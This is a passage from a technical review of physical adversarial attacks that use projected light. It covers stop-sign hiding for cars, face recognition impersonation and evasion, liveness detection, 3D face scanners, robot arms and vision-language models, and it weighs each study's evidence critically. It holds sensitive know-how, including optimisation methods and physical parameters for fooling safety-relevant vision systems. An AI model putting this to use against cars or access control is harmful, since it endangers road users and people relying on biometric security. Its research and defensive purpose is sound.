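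The untargeted rates may also be too high because an object can have several reasonable labels. A classifier may call the same clock a "wall clock" from one side and an "analog clock" from another. Han and colleagues treat the most common label over the 18 grey-lit views as correct. A test view then counts as a success if the classifier gives any other label, even if it would have done so without the attack. The results include no success rate for plain grey light, so it is unclear how often this happened. It would affect every row of the table in much the same way, so it could not explain the increase. Targeted attacks hardly have this problem, because they succeed only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label.

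Success rates also depended heavily on the choice of objects. With the same 18 viewpoints, the five original scenes gave averages of only 74.89% and 32.00%. For some targets, such as making a teddy bear look like "sunscreen", no method succeeded, which Han and colleagues attribute to the large difference in appearance and meaning between the two.

The evidence for the method's "view-invariant" label is also limited. In the one test for which Han and colleagues list every camera position, an envelope in the main experiment, the camera ranged from 57° to the left to 47° to the right but stayed between 63 and 75 cm from the scene. The results therefore support robustness to changes of angle at close range, but provide little evidence about a camera approaching from across a room. All the success rates also come from the three classifiers included in the loss, so it is unknown whether more viewpoints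 help against an unseen network.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems use vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about images. No published study appears to have tested a computed projector pattern on such a model. The closest experiment is in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, where Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a torch to shine a coloured triangle onto objects through a paper cut-out and a transparent plastic sheet. They describe this as the first physical attack on vision-language models, and say that earlier studies of lighting generally altered only image files.

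The triangle has nine adjustable numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that determine where its corners lie. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates from each round, searches for values that lower the probability of the correct label and spread the remaining probability over many wrong labels.

Most of the measurements are digital. On 300 photographs, the triangle reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from 93–98% to 11–36%. Zhao and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to larger models that answer questions. The share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6. These models process images with the same kind of CLIP encoder that the search had attacked, so transfer to them is easier than transfer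 between unrelated networks.

The digital triangle also simulates light poorly. It covers part of the picture with a colour at 50% transparency, which can darken a bright surface, while a torch can only add light.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues filmed real objects for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. In their examples, a model identified a backpack as a vase, or described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. OpenAI's version of CLIP had the lowest accuracy of the four models in the digital test, at 11%, but was among those the light fooled less often in the physical test. Digital results for light attacks may therefore not reliably show even which models are most vulnerable. The experiment shows that simple coloured light can mislead some older vision-language models. Nobody has yet tested whether a projector's finer control over colour and position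 would make the attack stronger.

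## Ambient light and the results on traffic signs

Bright surroundings weaken a projected pattern because the camera records the projector's light and the ambient light together. The simple colour model c = r(a + p) shows by how much. With the projector off, a spot on the surface reads ra. With the projector at its full output P, the same spot reads r(a + P). Dividing the second by the first gives

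r(a + P) / ra = 1 + P/a

Because the reflectance r cancels, the contrast that a projector can create at one spot on any matt surface depends only on the ratio of projected to ambient light, as long as the camera does not clip. Changing the exposure doesn't increase this contrast, because it scales both kinds of light equally.

For SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 800 lux of projected white light on their stop sign. With 120 lux of ambient light, the ratio of projected to ambient light is 6.7, so the projector can make a spot 7.7 times as bright as it is without projection. With 600 lux, the ratio is only 1.3, and the spot becomes at most 2.3 times as bright. On a sunny day with 18,000 lux of ambient light, the same projector would brighten the sign by about 4%.

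Colours fade for the same reason. Suppose the projector shines full blue on a white part of the sign, and its white light has the same tint as the room's. The blue reading rises while red and green stay at their ambient level. At 120 lux of ambient light, red and green are each 13% of the blue reading, which is a strong blue. At 600 lux they are 43%, which is much paler, and at 18,000 lux they are 96%, which is nearly white. On the red paint from the colour calibration example, blue overtakes red only if the ratio of projector light to ambient light exceeds 5. That is possible at 120 lux but not at 180 lux, where the ratio is 4.4.

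### The indoor tests

Lovisotto and colleagues ran the main experiment in a lecture theatre, at five levels of ambient light. They dimmed the ceiling lights slightly for 120 lux and used the normal lighting for 180 lux. For 300, 440 and 600 lux they added a floodlight and moved it closer to the sign. They compared these levels with daylight at sunrise or sunset, which is about 400 lux under a clear sky and 40 lux under cloud.

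The researchers computed a separate pattern for each of the four networks at each light level, 20 patterns in all, and used a phone to film each one on the sign from 1 to 12 m away and up to 30° to either side. They collected about 3,400 to 7,900 frames per pattern, roughly 105,000 in total.

The success rate is the share of frames in which the network did not find a stop sign. A detector missed the sign if it drew no box labelled "stop sign" with a score above its threshold, which was 0.4 for YOLOv3 and 0.6 for Mask R-CNN. The sign classifiers need a picture already cropped to the sign, so the researchers marked the sign by hand and used tracking software to follow it through the video.

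| Ambient light | Projected ÷ ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

These rates come from the full transfer table in the preprint by Lovisotto and colleagues and include only the results for each network with its own pattern. Their table of defence tests gives somewhat higher rates for Gtsrb-CNN without a defence, at 56.5% under 300 lux and 12.8% under 600 lux. It gives 69.1% for Lisa-CNN at 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain the differences, but both tables show the same decline.

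The light level needed to stop the attack varies by network. Mask R-CNN recovers between 180 and 300 lux, YOLOv3 mostly between 300 and 600 lux, and Lisa-CNN still fails in more than half the frames at 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues put the practical limit at about 400 lux, which would confine a daytime attack to dark overcast days or the hours near sunrise and sunset. They did not test below 120 lux. The attack should also work at night, by the ratio argument, but the projection would be easier to notice.

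Much of the decline already appears in simulation. For Gtsrb-CNN, the final optimisation loss, summed over 20 images, rose from 0.01 at 120 lux to 9.12 at 600 lux. That loss includes the probability of "stop sign", so the average probability was close to zero at 120 lux but could have been as high as 0.46 at 600 lux. The optimiser could not find a strong pattern among the colours still available in the brighter light, so errors in reproducing the pattern on the real sign cannot fully explain the decline.

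Mask R-CNN may resist the attack because it can recognise a sign by its outline, which light projected onto the sign's face cannot remove. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that it sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window. However, it is slower than YOLOv3, needing about 300 milliseconds per frame compared with 22.

The evidence is narrower than the number of frames suggests, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and all of them show the same sign in the same room. The published baseline without a projection covers only 180 lux. Even at that level, Lisa-CNN missed the unaltered sign in a few places, so some of its errors at 600 lux may not be due to the pattern. The floodlight was pointed at the sign, whereas daylight also brightens everything around it.

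### The drive before sunset

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested the attack from a moving car, on a private road at their university shortly before sunset. They mounted the sign 2 m above the ground, with the projector about 2 m in front of it, and drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. A phone inside the car filmed the approach. The ambient light on the sign was about 120 lux, so they reused the patterns they had computed indoors for that level.

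Outdoors at 120 lux, both sign classifiers missed the sign in 100% of frames, and both detectors missed it in over 77%, compared with at least 97% indoors. The researchers also drove at 190, 280 and 450 lux, but they plotted those results in an appendix to the preprint without stating success rates. They found that the headlights made no noticeable difference. They expect high beams to weaken the attack but did not test them.

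The recording runs from 18 m to about 7 m from the sign, where the sign left the picture because the phone pointed in a fixed direction. To stop at the sign, a car must recognise it at least v²/(2b) away, where v is the car's speed and b its braking rate. With comfortable braking of 3 m/s², a car at 15 km/h needs about 3 m, so it could still stop if it recognised the sign in the last 7 m, where the recording does not show the sign. A car at 50 km/h, a normal town speed, needs about 32 m. It would have to recognise the sign well before the first recorded frame, so the drive provides no evidence from the distance at which such a car has to decide.

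A projector standing 2 m from a road sign would also be easy to notice. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that more powerful projectors could deliver the same 800 lux from 7.5 to 13 m away, but they did not test these projectors.

### From missed frames to a missed sign

The four networks date from 2017 and 2018 and process each frame separately. A car's software can combine frames, and it may also have a map that shows the stop sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on the complete commercial systems of four car models from 2023 and 2024, but used printed patches instead of projections.

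Researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs, computing each attack on two public networks. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, network and car, with three runs of each. Every run failed in 28 of the combinations. Every run succeeded in the other two, both of which targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks that their patches were not made for.

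One likely reason for the failures is that cars can keep a detected sign in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign.

This makes a per-frame success rate misleading. If a pattern hides the sign with probability q at each of n independent opportunities, it hides the sign throughout the approach with probability qⁿ. With ten opportunities, a pattern that works 99% of the time hides the sign for the whole approach 90% of the time, but one that works 77% of the time does so only 7% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true figure for the second pattern would probably lie between 7% and 77%. The shortest display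 in the test was one second, so a car might also ignore a sign that appears in only one frame.

Memory also makes it less useful to switch on a projection for one chosen vehicle, because the car retains a sign it has already recognised. The projection has to work from the greatest distance at which the car can read the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues started their runs about 50 m away to make sure they began beyond that distance, while SLAP's measurements end at 18 m. Memory helps an attack that creates a false sign, because the car has to recognise the sign only once.

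The commercial tests took place on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, where SLAP's projector would have added about 3% to the light on the sign. To match the ratio of projected to ambient light in the 120-lux room, a projector in 25,000 lux of sunlight would have to put about 167,000 lux on the sign, roughly 200 times as much as SLAP's did. In such bright sunlight, a car is safe from this kind of projection whatever its software does. At dusk, its protection would depend on the software, and nobody appears to have published a test of a commercial car at that time of day.

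### Newer tests on driving systems and robots

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have aimed a computed projector pattern at a complete driving system or a robot. The newest projector-based attacks, *CAPAA* and *VIPA*, target image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues used a model car, and Kusakabe and colleagues used a model room. Researchers have tested more complete systems, but with simpler kinds of light.

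*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) comes closest to a projector attack on a moving vehicle. It used small research cars that steer by a single camera and drive at 1 to 2 m/s. Five seconds into each 13-second run, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The cars steered far off their normal course, while the load on their computers hardly changed. A person would also have seen the projections as ordinary lane lines, so the experiment shows that such a car follows projected markings but does not test whether a computed pattern can make it misread a scene that looks normal to people.

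*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) includes a test of openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. The researchers moved the device that runs it along a 1.65 m miniature road, where a lamp shining through two slits in a canopy cast strips of light on the surface. Openpilot mistook the strips for lane markings and shifted its path towards the opposite lane. It made the mistake earlier when the strips were brighter, as the ratio argument would predict. Openpilot was not steering a car in this test, and the light did not come from a projector.

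*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a near-infrared attack on traffic-sign classification. Some vehicle cameras record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. The attack uses a display whose moving lights blend into a picture, so the pattern does not have to reflect off the sign's paint.

Recent attacks on real robots have used patches or ordinary lamps. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2026) used patches against models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, 2026) attacked the same kind of model with a coloured spotlight. They searched in simulation for the most harmful colour, brightness, height and beam width, then tried the best candidates on a real robot arm.

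The arm had to pick up a red ball and put it in a black bin. With the SmolVLA model, it succeeded in 67.5% of 40 trials under normal light and in none under the spotlight. With a larger model, π0.5, its success rate fell from 77.5% to 25%. The cameras' automatic exposure and colour balance adjustments did not prevent the failures.

Most of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar lighting rather than the search. In simulation, randomly chosen spotlights reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 58–89%, depending on the set of tasks, to 8–22%, and the optimised spotlight reduced it to zero. Watanabe and colleagues did not report testing a random spotlight on the real arm, which leaves the same gap as the missing white-light control in the first part of Nichols and Jasper's experiment. If almost any strong lamp can stop a robot, an attacker gains little from a projector's finer control. After training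 with varied lighting, both models did at least as well under the spotlight as they originally had in normal light. A computed pattern might matter more against models trained this way.

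## Results on face recognition

A sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data. It does so by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent faces. Training brings the lists for one person close together and pushes those for different people apart. To compare a new photograph x with a stored photograph y, many systems compute the cosine of the angle between their lists, f(x) and f(y):

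similarity(x, y) = f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

The similarity is 1 if both lists point in the same direction and usually near 0 for two unrelated faces. The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker must raise the similarity to another person's stored photograph above the threshold to impersonate them, or lower the similarity to their own stored photograph below it to evade recognition.

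Engineers often set the threshold by the false accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. A rate of 0.01% means one wrong match in 10,000 such comparisons. A higher threshold lowers this rate but also rejects more genuine users, so success rates at different thresholds are not directly comparable.

### ALPA on live faces

For ALPA, Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 people in a room with fixed lighting and set each system's threshold to give a 0.01% false accept rate. They had white-box access to two open-source systems, FaceNet and SphereFace. They also attacked a commercial system with patterns computed on FaceNet. They always computed the pattern from a different photograph of the target than the enrolled one, which is realistic because an attacker rarely has the enrolled photograph.

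| Test | People | Attempts per system | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed person | 25 | 25 | 92% | 84% | 60% |
| Impersonate one of three given people | 15 | 15 | 93% | 80% | Not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar faces in a database | 10 | 50 | 88% | 78% | Not tested |
| Evade recognition | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The samples are small, so the success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 79% for the 15 successes out of 25 on the commercial system, and 35% to 93% for the 7 out of 10. All 25 people in the first test also tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson, so the 60% success rate is weak evidence about other targets.

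ALPA's rule that one matching image in about 30 seconds is enough raises the success rate. If each image matches with probability p, and the n images are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At ten images per second, each attempt would include n = 300 images. A pattern that matches in only 1% of images would then succeed in 95% of attempts. Neighbouring images are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but a pattern that fails on most images could still have a success rate of 92%. On a phone that locks after five failed images, the same pattern would have only about a 5% chance of success.

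The rule also loosens the threshold. With 300 independent comparisons, a false accept rate of 0.01% per image gives a stranger a 3% chance of matching without any attack.

An evasion attack should count as successful only if the score stays below the threshold in every image, since that is what avoiding a surveillance camera requires. Nguyen and colleagues define success only as exceeding the threshold, which fits impersonation. If they counted an evasion as successful after a single low score, turning the head might have been enough. The 100% rates are hard to interpret without knowing which rule they used.

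They report no control with plain light or with the projector off. Plain light is unlikely to explain the impersonations, since it would have to move the embedding towards one particular person. It is a serious alternative explanation for the evasions, because a bright patch on a cheek may lower the similarity whatever its pattern. Plain white light similarly disrupted the classification of some figurines in Nichols and Jasper's experiment.

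A test with the projector off would have been most useful for the five most similar faces, because they are the most likely to match without an attack. However, the success rates for these faces were slightly lower than for the fixed target. Natural resemblance therefore probably contributed little to the success rates, although different people took part in the two tests.

Nguyen and colleagues list extreme head poses as another cause of failure, in addition to those mentioned earlier (light over most of the face, strong room light and poor focus). They consider such poses unlikely in practice because the attacker is cooperating. They do not count how many attempts failed for each reason. In one successful impersonation of the commercial system, the light appeared to have disrupted the face detector, but the system matched the face to the target.

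### A small projector with unreliable colours

In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried impersonation with a portable projector and a phone camera. They concluded that accurate colour calibration was unattainable with this equipment.

They had followed OPAD's method of fitting one response curve to each colour channel. Such a curve is useful only if each input level produces a narrow range of output levels. On the portable projector, the ranges for different inputs overlapped heavily. If an input of 100 can produce the same reading as an input of 130, the attacker cannot tell which input would produce a desired colour.

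Jiang and colleagues blame low-quality optics and moiré, the bands that appear when a camera photographs a screen. They attribute the bands to differences between the camera's and projector's optics, and between the camera's shutter speed and the projector's refresh rate. The bands can fall in different places in each photograph, so a more careful curve fit would not remove them.

The projector also had fewer physical pixels than the image it accepted, so it merged neighbouring pixels of the pattern. To limit the loss, Jiang and colleagues divide the pattern into P patches of H×W pixels, each large enough to cover at least one physical pixel. They write the values in each patch b as a list x_b and add a penalty to the loss:

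ℓ_p = 1/(P(HW − 1)) Σ_b Σ_j |x_b(j) − x_b(j−1)|

This is the resolution-aware part of the method. A uniform grey patch has no penalty. For the 8×8 patches used in the experiments, the penalty also depends on the direction of the edges. If the values are listed row by row, a patch with a black left half and a white right half has 15 jumps between neighbouring values, while one with a black top half and a white bottom half has only one. The formula therefore discourages vertical edges far more than horizontal ones, for no reason connected with the projector.

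The colour-aware part changes the optimisation in three ways and adds no further loss. First, the pattern is grey, which reduces the damage from errors between colour channels. Second, each step blends in a randomly generated moiré image at 40% strength, so the pattern has to work despite the moiré bands. Third, the optimisation keeps each channel within the range where the projector's response is roughly linear, and randomly shifts the ends of that range by up to five levels because the measured limits are uncertain. The ranges were 63 to 242 for red, 25 to 216 for green and 25 to 204 for blue. A grey that fits all three must lie between 63 and 204, which is about 55% of the full scale.

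To avoid calibrating positions, they film the face briefly while moving the camera, choose five photographs from different angles, and compute one pattern that works on all five. This is similar to EOT, but uses real photographs instead of simulated changes.

Jiang and colleagues tested five real people and five artificial faces: a plastic head, a plaster head, two resin masks and a silicone mask. For each pattern they photographed the lit face from three viewpoints and kept the highest similarity. The table shows the average similarities for grey patterns on the real people. In each cell, the first number is from the digital simulation and the second was measured after projection.

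| Pattern computed for | Tested on ArcFace (threshold 0.28) | Tested on MobileFace (threshold 0.21) | Tested on FaceNet (threshold 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| MobileFace | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| FaceNet | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.88 → 0.68 |

All the averages are above the thresholds, including those for networks the pattern was not made for. Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100%, and that similarity fell by an average of 14% from simulation to projection. On the real people, grey patterns scored higher than coloured ones after projection in eight of the nine combinations, by about 0.04 on average. On the artificial faces the advantage was smaller, and grey and coloured patterns tied in five of the nine combinations.

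The near-perfect success rate is not comparable with ALPA's. The thresholds are the ones that gave the highest accuracy on a standard set of face pairs, and such thresholds normally accept more strangers than thresholds set for a 0.01% false accept rate. Most scores under projection are high enough that a somewhat stricter threshold would probably not have changed the outcome. However, the tables omit the similarity scores before projection, so they do not show how much the light raised them.

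The search starts from a grey photograph of the target. A limit on how far the pattern may differ from the attacker's own face should remove much of that photograph, but some may remain. A useful control for impersonation would be to project the target's photograph without optimising it. Jiang and colleagues do not report this control, so some of the measured success may come from the photograph rather than the optimisation.

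They tested the two adaptations separately on the white plastic head, with patterns made for ArcFace. The similarity on ArcFace after projection was 0.69 with the baseline method, 0.71 with the resolution-aware loss and 0.74 with the colour-aware changes. On FaceNet the figures were 0.66, 0.73 and 0.76, and on MobileFace they hardly differed. One head and one target are too few to show that these differences are reliable. The baseline also exceeded every threshold comfortably, so the attack on this head needed neither adaptation. The colour-aware changes might matter more on skin, since a white plastic head resembles a projection screen.

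For the commercial test, Jiang and colleagues submitted ten photographs, one per person or artificial face, to Face++, Baidu and Tencent. The average confidence scores were 70.2%, 80.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues do not give the companies' thresholds, so these scores cannot be converted into a success rate or compared with ALPA's 60%.

### ProjAttacker's model of skin and camera

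Jiang and colleagues dealt with unpredictable colours by making the pattern depend less on them. For ProjAttacker, Liu and colleagues instead tried to predict the colours from physics. They computed a 3D texture, which assigns a colour to each point on the surface of a face model, so that they could render the lit face from any angle.

Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker*, describe a light reflection function that predicts the colour of the lit skin from four sets of curves. S_p is the spectrum of the projector's light at a given pixel, S_n is the spectrum of sunlight, ρ is the fraction of each wavelength that skin reflects, and σ_K are the colour-matching functions, a published standard for how strongly an average human eye responds to each wavelength. The usual way to combine such curves is

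C_K = ∫ (S_p(λ) + S_n(λ)) ρ(λ) σ_K(λ) dλ

for three values of K, after which a fixed matrix converts the three results into red, green and blue. This resembles the integral behind OPAD's colour matrix. The difference is that OPAD's users photograph the actual object to measure the result, while ProjAttacker takes its curves from documentation and published data. An attacker can then prepare a pattern without measuring the face's colours, but any difference between the curves and the real situation becomes an error.

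Several differences are likely. Indoor lamps do not have the spectrum of sunlight, yet Liu and colleagues suggest using the attack on access control, phone unlocking and attendance systems, which are mostly indoors. Colour-matching functions describe how human eyes respond to light, and camera sensors respond differently. The four curves also leave out the direction of light, so they cannot predict shine or how light enters skin and comes out a short distance away.

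The reflectance curve is for Asian skin only, a category that covers a wide range of skin tones. Suppose the curve gives the values from the earlier skin example (0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for red, green and blue), but the attacker's skin reflects 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. Light that should add (0.12, 0.08, 0.06) to the face then adds only (0.06, 0.03, 0.02), which is half the predicted change in red and a third in blue.

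The effect on the attack may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Darker skin also reflects less room light, by the same factors, so the ratio between the lit and unlit parts of a matt face stays the same in every channel. The camera may also lengthen its exposure to compensate. But the curves leave out the mirror-like reflection from moist or oily skin, which hardly depends on pigment and so makes up more of the light from darker skin. Nobody appears to have tested the attack on people with a range of skin tones, which would show whether it depends on this choice of data.

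The second component is a neural network that imitates the camera's image processing. Camera software adjusts brightness, colour and noise in ways that the attacker cannot always differentiate. Liu and colleagues ran an open-source simulation of such software on ordinary photographs, collected 2,270 pairs of inputs and outputs, and trained a network to reproduce the changes. Besides the image, the network takes six settings for contrast, saturation, brightness curve, colour correction and two kinds of noise reduction. The exponent of the brightness curve ranges from 0.4 to 2, so an input value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.76 to 0.25. An attacker can vary the settings during optimisation to find a pattern that works with many cameras. None of the settings produces moiré, which Jiang and colleagues could not remove by calibration.

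Liu and colleagues report that the method was effective in both digital and physical evaluations. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to prevent face recognition, names ProjAttacker as an example of how modelling the camera closes the gap between digital and physical attacks. Hui Wei is listed as an author of both works, so this judgement is not independent.

### Fifty tests of alignment

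Liu and colleagues also state that 50 physical tests confirmed calibration problems were negligible. This claim is about alignment, meaning where the pattern lands on the face. The pattern contains eyes, a nose and eyebrows, and the attacker lines it up with the real eyebrows, the outer corner of the right eye and the bottom of the nose. Random shifts and rotations during optimisation allow for small alignment errors.

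Read this way, the statement doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who also managed without precise alignment but could not calibrate the colours. Both groups used patterns that still work when slightly out of place. The two accounts conflict over colour, because the reflection function assumes that each input produces one predictable spectrum, and Jiang and colleagues found that their small projector did not behave this way. Liu and colleagues recommend a compact, portable projector too. A better model than Jiang and colleagues' may behave more predictably, but its documentation would not reveal moiré, which also depends on the camera.

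The supplement does not give an alignment error, a success rate for the 50 tests or a description of the people tested. Even if none of the 50 tests had failed because of alignment, the true rate of such failures could be as high as about 6%. A stronger test would shift the pattern by known distances and measure how quickly the similarity falls.

Colour errors may matter less for faces than for other targets. ALPA's single colour correction was good enough for most attempts on faces but did poorly on a book. Grey patterns did at least as well as coloured ones in almost all the tests by Jiang and colleagues. If face recognition depends mainly on light and dark areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, an attack can succeed even when its colours are considerably wrong. This would explain why all three groups report success despite their different calibrations, but nobody has tested it directly,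 for instance by projecting one pattern with deliberately wrong colours.

### The user study and the liveness claim

The supplement also describes a user study with 30 people. Liu and colleagues first taught them about physical adversarial attacks, then asked them to compare ProjAttacker with a printed patch and a 3D-printed attack. Each person chose the best of the three for stealthiness, which they judged from pictures, for practicability and for appearance, which gave 90 answers. This ranks the three methods, but it cannot show whether a guard would overlook someone with a projector shining on their face, because even the method voted stealthiest could still be conspicuous.

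Liu and colleagues also claim that ProjAttacker has an advantage against liveness detection, which checks whether the camera sees a living person or a photograph, screen or mask. They argue that masks often fail this check because they cover the face, whereas projected light leaves it uncovered. This is reasonable for checks that look for blinking, movement or depth, which a lit face still has, but weaker for checks that examine the texture and colour of skin, which the projection changes.

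*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), which introduced the 3D-printed attack in the user study, notes that most earlier studies of physical attacks did not measure how often the attacks passed practical defences. A pass rate needs a baseline, because a detector that accepts everything would let any attack through.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested a different optical trick. They placed an angled sheet of glass in front of a camera so that it reflected a target's face from a tablet over another face. Instead of living subjects, they photographed faces on a laptop screen. Their liveness detectors rejected fewer than 6.67% of the genuine samples, which they regard as support for this design. But if those samples were the pictures of the laptop screen, as their description suggests, the detectors accepted more than 93%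 of photographs of a screen as live people. Liveness detectors are partly meant to catch such photographs, and two of the three were trained on data that included them. Getting a reflection past these detectors is therefore weak evidence that it would get past a good one.

### False depth in a 3D scanner

Some face recognition systems measure the shape of the face with structured light and ignore its colours. In 2023, Li, Li and colleagues, in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, used a projector to make such a scanner measure the wrong shape. (They are not the group behind CAPAA.)

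The scanner projects N striped images in which the brightness varies as a smooth wave, and each image shifts the wave by 1/N of its length. If I_n is the brightness of one camera pixel in image n, the position φ within the wave follows from

tan φ = Σ I_n sin(2πn/N) / Σ I_n cos(2πn/N)

Steady room light adds the same amount to every image, and it cancels because the sines and cosines each sum to zero over a full cycle. The reflectance also cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. The attack therefore depends on where the stripes appear to be, and the attacker has little need for colour calibration.

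The scanner uses φ to identify which projector column lit the point, then calculates the point's depth from that column. If the attacker shifts the stripes, the scanner identifies the wrong column and places the point too near or too far. In the earlier geometric example, a shift of 7.6 mm corresponded to a depth of 3 cm, so shifting a stripe that far could add or remove a nose in the scan.

Li and colleagues developed two versions of the attack. The first changes the scanner's own stripes, so the attacker has to control its projector, which is a strong assumption for a locked door or a phone. The second adds light from another projector and targets scanners that use a neural network to estimate depth from a single striped image. A scanner that takes several shifted images should resist the simplest form of the second attack, because a fixed pattern from another projector would cancel in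 the formula above, just as room light does, as long as the camera did not saturate.

Li and colleagues predict how the added light changes the image by estimating the reflectance and surface direction at each point of the face from a photograph. This method adapts to the person, unlike ProjAttacker's single curve. It still treats skin as matt, although they acknowledge that skin is translucent. They also found that an S-shaped curve fitted their projectors' brightness better than the usual power curve.

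In simulation, the first version caused a wrong identification in about 95% of cases and a match to the attacker's chosen identity in 47%. Patterns that caused a wrong answer in one network did so in another only 32% of the time on average, compared with 18% for an older method. Several changes to the optimisation, including averaging over random head movements in 3D, together raised the rate of matches to the chosen identity on one network by 34 percentage points.

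Li and colleagues then tested 10 people at a distance of about 1.5 m and report 90% untargeted and 40% targeted success for both versions. With one attempt per person, that would be nine and four successes. The networks could only output one of the people in their training data, with no option for "unknown". A real lock would apply a threshold and might reject the distorted face, in which case a wrong identification would not open the door. The targeted rate matters more for security, and a threshold would probably lower it. Li and colleagues expect the attack to extend to infrared scanners, but their experiments used visible light and a scanner they built themselves.

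## Attack success against visibility

A stronger projected pattern usually succeeds more often but is also easier to see. In a linear classifier, for example, the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so doubling every change to the picture doubles both the drop in the score and the difference that someone might notice. Many deep networks, though not linear, behave roughly this way for small changes.

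A physical attack also needs to be stronger than the minimum that changes the classifier's answer in simulation, because camera noise and simulator errors can cancel part of its effect. Huang and Ling saw this when they adapted PerC-AL, a digital attack that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Its patterns failed when projected onto the real object, so they made the attack continue until the classifier was confident in the wrong answer.

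### Measures of visibility

Most of these papers measure visibility by comparing two photographs, one with the adversarial pattern and one without. They use the L2 error and four other measures.

The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, so one bright dot can make it large. It doesn't measure how much of the picture changed.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared change. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

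PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to an RMSE of 2.55 levels out of 255, or 1% of the scale. Doubling the RMSE lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

ΔE estimates how different two colours look to a person. The oldest version is the straight-line distance between them in Lab space, √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²). These papers use CIEDE2000, which weights differences in lightness, colour strength and hue separately, because people notice a small shift in a greyish colour more easily than the same shift in a vivid one. As a rule of thumb, a ΔE of about 1 is the smallest difference people can see between two plain patches side by side. The papers report the average ΔE over the whole picture.

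SSIM compares the two pictures, A and B, in small windows. If μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance between the pictures, then

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can disagree. Suppose the projector brightens every pixel by 10 levels in a picture with an average brightness of 120. The PSNR is only 28 dB, which is poor by the standards of these attacks. But the SSIM is about 0.997, because the texture is unchanged and the average brightness changes little.

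### How SPAA balances the two aims

SPAA works on the photograph that the simulator PCNet predicts. For a targeted attack, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from a plain grey pattern.
2. Predict the photograph. Compute the classifier's confidence in the wanted label and d, the L2 difference from the grey-lit scene.
3. If the confidence is below 0.9 or d is below a chosen threshold, change the pattern in the direction that raises the confidence.
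4. Otherwise, change the pattern in the direction that reduces d.
5. Clip the pattern to the projector's range and return to step 2.

After 50 rounds, the algorithm returns the successful pattern with the smallest d. An untargeted attack lowers the confidence in the correct label instead.

Steps that raise the confidence have a fixed length of 2, and steps that reduce visibility have a fixed length of 1. A step of length 2 spread evenly over the pattern's 196,608 values would change each by about 1.2 levels out of 255, so the attack builds up gradually.

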